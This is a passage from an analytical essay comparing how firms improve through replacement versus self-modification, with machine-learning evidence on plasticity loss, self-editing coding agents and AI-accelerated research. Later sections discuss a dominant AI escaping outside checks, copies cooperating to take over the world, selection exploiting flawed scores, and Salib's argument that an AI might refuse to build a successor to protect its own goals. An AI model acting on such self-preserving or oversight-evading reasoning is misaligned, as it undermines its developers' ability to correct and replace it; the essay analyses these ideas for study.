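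The main weakness is that miners made many of the changes informally, so Schmitz could not measure how much each one contributed. The gain also seems to have been a single jump, since output per hour at the Minnesota mines was no higher in 1995 than in 1987. The threat led the mines to cut wasted time, but this episode is poor evidence that threats sustain innovation for decades.

It is puzzling that the mines had tolerated so much waste. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) model the episode in an industry where companies and unions had divided the profits from weak competition. But Schmitz points out that this cannot explain why they left machines idle, since running them would have given the two sides more money to divide. Schmitz suggests that they may not have agreed on how to share the savings, or may not have trusted each other to keep a bargain.

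A new local competitor had not solved the problem either. Inland Steel opened a Minnesota mine in the late 1970s, but it operated under essentially the same union contract and taxes as the older mines, so it gave them little reason to change.

### Incumbents near and far from the frontier

The Great Lakes mines could respond because better methods were readily available. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, argue that the threat of entry discourages improvement in incumbents too far behind to compete.

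Suppose a firm will earn 80 if it doesn't innovate and 100 if it does. An entrant with the latest technology may arrive and take the market. If the firm is near the technological frontier, innovating will let it keep its market and earn 100 even if the entrant arrives. If it is far behind, the entrant will drive it out whether or not it innovates. The table shows how much each firm gains from innovating.

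| Chance of entry | Gain for a firm near the frontier | Gain for a firm far behind |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 − 0.8 × 80 = 36 | 0.8 × (100 − 80) = 16 |
| 60% | 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 68 | 0.4 × (100 − 80) = 8 |

A greater threat therefore encourages firms near the frontier and discourages those further behind, much as competition discourages laggards in the inverted-U model.

Aghion and colleagues tested this with data on 5,161 domestically owned manufacturing establishments in Britain between 1987 and 1993. They measured entry as the share of an industry's employment at sites opened that year by foreign firms new to that industry in Britain. They used foreign firms because these were the most likely to bring the latest technology. They measured each British industry's distance from the frontier by comparing its output per worker with that of its American equivalent.

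Foreign firms choose which industries to enter, and they may avoid those where incumbents are improving quickly. Aghion and colleagues therefore used only the variation in entry that they could trace to changes in policy, namely the European Union's single market programme, privatizations under the Thatcher government and interventions by the British competition authority. The table shows the effect of raising the foreign entry rate by half a percentage point (one standard deviation).

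| Position of the British industry | Change in incumbents' annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| Near the frontier (10th percentile of distance) | +2.0 percentage points |
| Median | +0.7 points |
| Far behind (90th percentile) | −0.6 points |

These effects are large, since incumbents' average growth was only about 1% a year. A rough calculation from the estimates suggests that entry stopped helping incumbents once American productivity was 40% to 50% higher than British productivity. Patenting by 174 British companies followed the same pattern, so incumbents near the frontier seem to have innovated rather than just copied the entrants.

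New British-owned firms had no measurable effect on incumbents' productivity or patents. Their plants were on average about a tenth the size of the foreign entrants' plants, and the firms seldom had better technology than the incumbents. An industry can therefore have a lot of firm turnover without much pressure on its established firms.

The main doubt is whether the study measures the threat of entry or entry itself. Nobody can observe a threat directly, so Aghion and colleagues used the previous year's actual entry as a proxy. But entrants can also help incumbents by showing them new methods. Aghion and colleagues reply that if learning explained the gains, the incumbents furthest behind should have gained most, because they had most to learn. This is reasonable, but firms near the frontier may be better at learning from entrants.

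Aghion and colleagues reject this possibility too, because firms further behind generally grew faster, which suggests that being behind did not stop them learning. This argument seems weaker, since a firm may catch up by learning old, widely known methods and still be unable to learn those of the newest entrant. The evidence that foreign entry affected incumbents is therefore stronger than the evidence that incumbents were responding to a threat.

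### Management advice for Indian textile firms

Incumbents may also fail to improve because they don't know how. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested this with a field experiment among 17 family-owned cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The firms were large, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales.

The researchers hired an international consulting firm to introduce 38 management practices, such as recording stocks of yarn and holding daily meetings about quality. Before the experiment, 93% of the plants that later received help recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% monitored them every day, and none had a standard procedure for acting on the results.

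Consultants spent a month at every plant in the experiment, assessing how it was run and recommending changes. Plants in a randomly chosen group of firms then received four more months of help making the changes. Those plants raised their use of the recommended practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points at the plants that got only the assessment.

Relative to the comparison plants, TFP in the plants that received help rose by about 17% in the first year. These plants produced more cloth because they had fewer defects and their looms broke down less often. They also held less stock and needed less labour to mend bad fabric. The researchers estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling. Within three years, the firms that received help had also opened more plants.

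Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of them (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011 working paper), and others doubted they would make much difference. Many directors agreed to larger changes only after a small trial worked in one part of the factory.

Competition had not removed the badly managed firms either. Each firm's directors all came from one family, and a well-run firm could not easily expand once its directors had no time left to supervise new plants. Barriers to starting new firms also protected the existing ones.

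Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the firms nine years after the experiment began. All 17 still existed and agreed to take part. One that had received help was closing, but only because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over. The table shows the share of the 38 practices in use, as reported in the 2018 working paper.

| Plants | Before | End of the experiment | 2017 |
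|---|---|---|---|
| Given four months' help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Given only the assessment | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The gap between the two groups narrowed from 20 points to 14 in these raw figures. After adjusting for each plant's starting level, Bloom and colleagues estimated that the gap was still about 20 points. Output per worker was 35% higher at the firms that had received help, but this was an indirect measure, and the researchers could not afford to collect the data needed to recalculate TFP.

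Plants were most likely to drop a practice when their manager left, when the directors became busier or when few other firms used it. Firms often copied practices between their own plants, but few practices spread to other firms, even after nine years. This fits Yudkowsky's and Gwern's view that companies are bad at passing on what they know.

The sample of 17 firms is small, and firms in a more competitive market might have found these practices on their own. But because researchers chose at random which firms got help, the experiment is the clearest evidence here that incumbents can improve a great deal without any change in their rivals. It is weaker evidence that help starts continual improvement, because the firms later hired more consultants and improved their marketing but also gave up many of the practices they had learned.

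### Replacement, the threat of replacement and outside help

New owners can have a similar effect to consultants. Schmitz describes Robe River, an Australian iron ore mine whose new owners replaced the senior managers in 1986, although the mine was not in crisis. The new managers abruptly ended restrictive work practices, despite opposition from the unions and the regional government. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled. Other Australian mines did not try this for many years, although they could presumably have made similar gains.

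Actual replacement, the threat of replacement and outside help are therefore separate causes of improvement. Most of the gain in American telecommunications equipment required capital to move from worse plants to better ones. The Minnesota mines improved when Brazilian mines merely became able to undercut them. The Indian firms improved with outside help, without losing customers to a better rival or expecting to.

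The Minnesota and Indian gains both came from existing plants. In Minnesota, the gains depended on a threat from a competitor with lower costs, and British evidence suggests that such a threat helps only incumbents with a realistic chance of keeping their market. The Indian firms improved without needing a competitive threat, but they did need help from someone who already knew a better method, and a manager willing to try it. They also benefited from other companies' experience, since all 38 practices were already standard in American, European and Japanese factories.

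## Machine-learning experiments that compare modifying a system with replacing it

AI developers, like the owners of an ageing factory, can keep improving the system they have or build a new one. But researchers can copy an AI system exactly, which nobody can do with a firm, so they can try both routes from the same starting point.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network is a large formula that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. It has layers of simple units, and adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next layer. Training starts from random weights. For each example, an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one, works out which small changes to the weights would have reduced the error, and makes them. Developers usually stop training a network before they release it, and its weights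 then stay fixed.

### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues, is the standard evidence that long training can make a network less able to learn new tasks. The researchers made a sequence of thousands of tasks from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In each task, they trained a network to distinguish two categories, using 600 pictures of each, and tested it on pictures it had not seen. The network kept its weights from one task to the next.

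An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Guessing gives 50%, so the network lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so the network must have become worse at learning. This differs from forgetting, in which a network learns a new task well but can no longer do an old one.

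Another of their experiments directly compares modifying a network with replacing it. The researchers trained a network to recognize 5 categories of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they also trained a new network from scratch on the same categories. The old network did better at first because its earlier learning helped, but by the end it was about 5 percentage points behind the new one.

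Dohare and colleagues restored the ability to learn by resetting a few units at a time:

1. During training, the algorithm keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest score, leaving out units it has reset recently.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights.
4. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset unit does not disturb the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

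Very rare resets were enough to stop the decline. The reset rate was one in 100,000 per training step, so the algorithm reset one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 steps. Random weights make the units of a new network respond to different things. Long training gradually reduces this variety, and resets keep adding to it. The same network goes on learning while new parts continually replace old ones within it, as with a firm that closes its worst plants.

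*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar decline in programs that learn by trial and error, and found that changing how each unit responds to its inputs reduced it. According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), networks made only of linear units don't lose plasticity, but they can learn only linear relationships. The decline therefore depends on a network's design, which counts against treating it as an example of a general law that adapted systems rot, as Hanson proposed.

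### Plasticity in language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, and so on through eight languages before starting again with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

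Experience with other languages at first made the larger models quicker to learn Vietnamese. Eventually the trend reversed in every model. It reversed after the first cycle in the two smallest and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the turning points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. By this formula, the decline begins after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This fits a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, which found that models with 1 billion parameters became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but found no consistent sign of this at 7 billion parameters.

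For a trillion parameters, the formula gives roughly 540 trillion tokens, well above the tens of trillions that developers have reported using. This estimate is little more than a guess, because such a model is 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment. The measured effects were also small. The 314-million-parameter model improved by only about 1.5% before its trend reversed, compared with the 12-point fall on ImageNet.

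Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed together, as in ordinary training, so switching between languages was not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting ability after 475 billion tokens of mixed text, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

Resetting unused units may not be enough in language models. Resets repair inactive units, and in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of units had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, even though its share of inactive units did not rise from the fifth cycle on. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several other possible causes, and none tracked the decline in every model. They did not test a remedy, but they mention a 2026 study by Cho and colleagues that did, using models with over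 a billion parameters. That study covered only eight tasks, which may be too few for the problem to appear.

### Ten months of changes against a fresh start

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches on a much larger system. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself for ten months, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions. During those months, OpenAI's developers changed the network's size, the information it received and the rules of the game. Each time, they transferred the existing weights to the new design in a way that preserved the system's skill, which they called surgery.

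They then trained a new network from random weights, using only the final design. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the original network, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the original.

The new network benefited from ten months of decisions about how to build and train it, so its success is not clear evidence for replacement alone. The developers estimated that starting again after each of about twenty major changes would have taken 40 months. Modifying the old network was therefore a faster way to find a good design, although training a new one made better use of that design. The knowledge carried over through the developers' code and settings rather than the old weights.

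### An agent that edits its own code

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that gives the model tools, prompts it at each step and runs the code it writes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and let the agent rewrite the program around it. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

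1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. At first the archive holds one simple agent, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a coding task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get another 140.
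5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

A parent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solved half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

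Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. The benchmarks were SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran three restricted versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
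| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the system built only on its latest agent and hardly improved, because one bad change damaged the agent that had to make the next one. Going back to the best agent so far recovered about two thirds of the difference between this version and the full system. This gain requires a record of past versions but no variety among current ones. The other third came from also building on agents that were not the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

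The fourth row shows what happened when agents did not improve at making improvements. The starting agent found some useful changes early, but progress soon slowed, and it finished 10 or 11 points behind the full system. Luck probably doesn't explain gaps of this size, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model inside the starting agent and the best evolved agent. They replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench, and o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Polyglot. The Polyglot scores here are for the full benchmark.

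| Agent and model | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, original model | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Starting agent, replacement model | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| Evolved agent, original model | 50.0% | 30.7% |
| Evolved agent, replacement model | 59.5% | 33.3% |

On Polyglot, a new model raised the starting agent's score slightly more than 80 rounds of self-modification did, and combining the two added little. On SWE-bench, the new model did not improve the starting agent's score but raised the evolved agent's score by 9.5 points. How much each change contributes therefore depends on which is made first, just as there is no unique way to divide an industry's growth between firms that improve and firms that expand.

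The experiment tested a limited kind of self-improvement, because the agents could not retrain the model or change the rules for choosing parents. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the best agent still performed worse than the best commercial agents of the time.

### AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, keeps a population of programs that solve a given problem. Language models propose changes, an automatic test scores each result, and good and unusual programs become the basis for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previously known method. It did worse when it had to start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier results. AlphaEvolve also shortened the training of Gemini, the family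 of models it runs on, by about 1%, though it doesn't rewrite itself.

Later systems changed parts of the design that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, so a mediocre agent can count as valuable if its descendants do well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure that modifies them, and reports gains across several fields. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience, so an improvement can spread beyond one line of descent.

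Live-SWE-Agent, also covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, without producing successive generations of agents. It is a clear case of modification, and it suggests that a capable enough model may need less trial and error. It is hard to say which design is best, because newer agents also tend to run on stronger language models, and the Polyglot results show how much difference a model can make.

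### Whether a population copes better with surprises

All these systems improve against a test that somebody wrote in advance. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that evolution does something harder by producing organisms that cope with changes nobody foresaw. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where we can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where we can't list the possibilities.

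Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results, and its mathematics usually assumes that the agent will work in the same world it trained in. Developers try to make agents robust by imagining what might go wrong and adding it to the training. Lehman and colleagues call this "anticipate-and-train". They doubt that generalizing from familiar cases is enough. For example, it is wiser not to eat an unfamiliar mushroom, even if it looks like several edible ones.

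They call the alternative "diversify-and-filter", and they include market competition and science in it as well as evolution. In their account, four features of evolution make it robust:

- Only lineages that persist through long periods of change remain.
- Evolution keeps producing many different ways of living, each in effect a bet on the future.
- Organisms create new problems for one another, so the tests keep changing.
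- Any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

Keeping many variants makes it more likely that at least one will survive an unforeseen change. If each of 20 variants has a 10% chance of surviving and they fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive don't fail independently, because they all run on the same language model, and a change that the model can't handle would make all of them fail.

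Lehman and colleagues' examples make evolution look more reliable than it is. They cite zebra mussels, which came from Europe in ships' ballast tanks and spread through the Great Lakes. We notice invaders like these because they succeeded, but ecologists think most introduced species never establish themselves. Life as a whole has been extremely robust even though over 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct. The argument therefore supports keeping a population of systems, but it gives no reason to expect any particular system to last.

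Lehman and colleagues' other main example may count against their argument. They say that a self-driving car trained only in the United States would be unlikely to cope with British roads, whereas American drivers manage it. Those drivers adapt by using a general ability to learn, without any selection among them. Evolution produced that ability, but an individual who has it can handle many surprises alone. The main disagreement is over whether training can produce an equally general ability. Lehman and colleagues admit that the failures of current models are "a moving target" and that larger models have been very successful, but they doubt that scale alone will be enough.

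Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would expose an evolved population and a conventionally trained agent to the same unforeseen change. The nearest evidence here comes from running Zhang and colleagues' evolved agents on a benchmark they had not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Keeping an archive therefore did not guarantee robustness even to a different set of coding tasks.

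### How developers replace their models

Developers usually train a new generation of language model from random weights, partly because old weights don't fit a network of a different size or layout. They usually continue training an existing model for smaller updates. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model from scratch and then made R1, a model specialized in reasoning, by training V3's base version further. The leading American companies publish much less, so outsiders can't count how many of their releases began from random weights.

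Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse data, code and tests, and they often train it on text that earlier models wrote. Unlike a company's culture, all of this can be copied without errors. Yudkowsky doubts that companies accumulate improvements as species do, and one of his main reasons is that company culture is not copied accurately enough. That reason does not apply to what developers reuse between models.

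The leading developer has also changed often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by how long a human programmer would need for the hardest software tasks they can complete. According to Understanding AI, that time rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had been released two months earlier and reached half that time.

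OpenAI led on this measure until mid-2024. Going by METR's published estimates, the lead then changed hands about ten times by February 2026, mostly between OpenAI and Anthropic, although many of the gaps were smaller than the margin of error. The company that lost the lead usually regained it with its next model, so this is creative destruction mainly among incumbents, with little firm turnover.

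Anthropic began as a spinoff. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and like the founders of many leading car companies, they had disagreed with their employer's direction. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI. A new firm can evidently still catch up with a more experienced leader in this industry.

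### Faster improvement within one company

The best evidence on how quickly one company can improve through successive models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

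The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
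| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last figure is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The result also depends on models the public cannot use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the released models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, while the unreleased ones show continued acceleration.

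Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers move faster.

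*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that if AI is responsible for doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Suppose half of progress normally comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Improving methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each, tripling that progress through researchers' work alone requires nine times as much work.

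Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. These estimates depend heavily on a simple model, but they suggest that earlier AI models now do a large part of the work of producing their successors.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year. This is evidence against the idea that an organization must soon run out of ways to improve itself, although one year is short compared with the decades over which firms age.

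All of this counts as Anthropic improving itself if the unit of study is the company, but as replacement if the unit is the model, since each model gave way to a better one. The same ambiguity arises with the American retail chains that opened better shops. Anthropic also had strong rivals throughout, and the assessment does not compare it with a developer that had none, so it cannot show how much of the effort behind these models was a response to competition.

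## What firm turnover implies for a single dominant AI

If companies keep improving only because better ones replace them, an AI with no rivals should eventually stop improving. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An organization without competitors eventually stops improving.
2. It stops because lasting progress requires many competitors that try different things, with the better ones displacing the worse.
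3. A dominant AI would have no competitors.
4. An AI faces the same limits as an organization.
5. A dominant AI would therefore eventually stop improving.

This goes further than the writers who inspired it. Robin Hanson came closest, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

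The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

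Hanson therefore doubted that a small team, or a single AI, could get far ahead of everyone else. This suggests that a dominant AI is unlikely to arise, but it doesn't show that one would stop improving once it existed. Engelbart's team lacked a community, but a community doesn't have to consist of competitors. A dominant AI that served most of the world would have more users to learn from than any company has had.

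The forum post *Intelligence explosion in organizations* supports the argument even less. Its concern is powerful organizations whose motives are unlike ours, and it doesn't imply that an organization without rivals would stop improving.

### Organizations that had no rivals

Few organizations have had a market to themselves, and some improved much more than others. Output per hour in the Great Lakes iron mines hardly grew in the 1970s, when foreign ore was too expensive to compete. But the Aluminum Company of America cut its price by almost 90% over four decades without an American competitor. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, invented the transistor in 1947, when AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. All these organizations could hire engineers, buy machines and read research from outside, so they are poor evidence about an AI system with nothing independent around it.

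The Soviet Union comes closer, because the state owned nearly all its industry. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. This is probably the best historical support for the sceptical argument. But the country had military rivals and could copy foreign technology, so a lack of competitors was not its only problem.

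Soviet planners also had a calculation problem. Gwern notes in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that a planner with a good enough algorithm could in theory allocate resources as well as an ideal market. Soviet planners would have had to solve for millions or billions of variables, which their computers could not do. Large companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, and an AI could presumably do better still. But this helps only with allocating products that already exist, such as steel, and not with discovering substitutes for them.

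### Whether one AI would lead by enough

According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead grows when earlier wins help it win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. He said the lead shrinks when information leaks, firms share standards, or firms buy from one another. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but added recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

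In a later post, *Foom Update*, Hanson still found a runaway system unlikely, partly because the best AI systems were not much better than the second- and third-best. That still seems right, since the lead on METR's measure has changed hands about ten times. Hanson also observed that AI systems then did essentially nothing to improve themselves, which is no longer true. METR's finding that AI help has sped up Anthropic's research makes Yudkowsky's recursivity more plausible, but so far the faster pace has not eliminated Anthropic's rivals.

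### Competition under one owner

A dominant AI could still contain units that compete with each other. American retail chains raised their productivity by opening better branches and closing worse ones, so competition between units doesn't require a separate owner for each.

Gwern describes a machine-learning example, in which DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. It worked at two levels:

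1. Within each game, an agent learned from points for events such as taking a flag. Each agent had its own weights for how much these events mattered.
2. After each set of matches, the system compared how often the agents won.
3. It replaced the worst agents with altered copies of better ones, including their point weights and training settings.

The agents would have learned very slowly from wins alone, because each game's result gives at most one bit of information about thousands of actions. Points gave much faster feedback, but an agent could collect them and still lose by neglecting its team. DeepMind therefore selected agents on wins, which removed those that had learned to collect points at the expense of winning. This process had variation, inheritance and replacement without any outside competitor.

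This is a strong reply to the claim that progress needs many competing organizations, but it leaves out how the owner decides who has won.

### When nobody else checks the measure

The rules of capture the flag determine who wins, but companies have no such rules for judging their own projects. Daniel Levinthal's strategy book *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* starts from the fact that profits and losses fall on a firm as a whole. Managers must decide how much of the result to credit to each person or project. A retail chain can at least compare its branches by sales to shoppers who could have gone elsewhere. A dominant AI would have to choose its own measure, and no rival would take its customers if it chose badly.

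Suppose an owner tries ten variants in each round and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the winner beats the average by about 1.54 standard deviations. The expected gain in true quality, in standard deviations of quality, is 1.54 × ρ, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between score and quality.

| Correlation of score with true quality | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
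|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.54 | 1.23 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1.54 | −0.31 |

The owner sees the same progress in every row. The correlation may also fall over time, because selection favours variants that exploit flaws in the score. In a competitive market, a firm in the bottom row would eventually lose its customers and could go bankrupt.

How much the lack of rivals matters depends on what the AI is used to improve. Without rivals, it can still test whether a chip runs faster, a forecast came true or a proof is correct, but judging whether a long-term plan is wise is much harder.

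Bankruptcy also corrects only one kind of mistake, failing to cover costs. If a dominant AI pursued a goal that harmed people, its own measure of success would not show that the goal was wrong, and the AI could keep getting better at pursuing it. The lack of an outside check is therefore a better reason to worry about what a dominant AI would do than to expect it to stop improving.

Unforeseen change is a harder problem for a single owner. A market produces the variety that Lehman and colleagues recommend without anyone planning it, because owners disagree about what will work. A single owner would have to keep paying for variants that score badly today in case one proves useful later.

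### Copies, and companies made of people

Companies may improve slowly because they consist of people. Gwern points out that companies have to motivate their staff with stock options, slogans and loyalty to colleagues, since employees don't directly feel the company's losses in the market. Luke Muehlhauser argued that the size of the skull limits the brains a company can use, while an AI could be large enough to fill a warehouse.

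The forum post's reply to Muehlhauser was that companies also own warehouses of computers. But when the post appeared, people still had to decide what those computers should do. An AI that also made those decisions would avoid more of the limits that companies face.

Developers can also copy an AI exactly, which gives it the accurate inheritance that Yudkowsky thought companies lacked. An improvement to one copy can spread to all of them. This is the clearest reason to doubt that an AI faces the same limits as an organization.

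Copying can be too exact for selection to work, however. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky considers tiny self-replicating machines whose instructions are encrypted so that changing a single bit scrambles everything. All the working machines would be identical, leaving no variation for selection to act on. A dominant AI made up of identical copies would have to create variation on purpose. This may not be difficult, since Yudkowsky thinks most of the complex features of companies already come from deliberate design.

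Identical copies of an AI also share blind spots, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, which all run on one language model. A thousand copies could check the same work and all miss the same flaw.

Readers of the forum post disagreed about whether copies would keep cooperating. One thought that thousands of copies of the same person, each thinking ten times faster than a human, would share a goal and could take over the world. Another replied that the copies would soon diverge and become more like identical twins, who don't automatically cooperate. If so, a dominant AI could have some of the management problems of a large company. But unlike an employer, it could delete a copy that had diverged and start a fresh one.

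Another reader expected large AI systems to suffer from diminishing returns, because computers spend more time communicating as their number grows. Someone replied that for many tasks the total overhead grows no faster than n × log n, where n is the number of machines. Going from a thousand machines to a million would then only double the overhead per machine, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. This holds for work that divides into separate pieces, such as searching a database. Research may scale much less well, because one experiment often can't begin until another has produced a result.

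### Why an AI might not build its successor

An AI that could improve itself might also decline to. Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons that it threatens people. Salib uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a system that pursues goals would act.

Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips. It might learn to value bending metal into clip shapes, because bending earned the rewards. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that coincided with the reward in training but differs from it. If the AI then trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting clips is quicker and learn to value casting. The successor is better by the original reward but disastrous for the first AI's goal, because it will use up metal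 that could have been bent.

The AI could copy the reward exactly, but that would not help, because the reward is not the real goal of either AI. Each AI's real goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody yet knows how to interpret fully. Salib replied to critics that an AI runs the same risk if it modifies itself, since the new version might not share the old one's goals and would then not want to change back.

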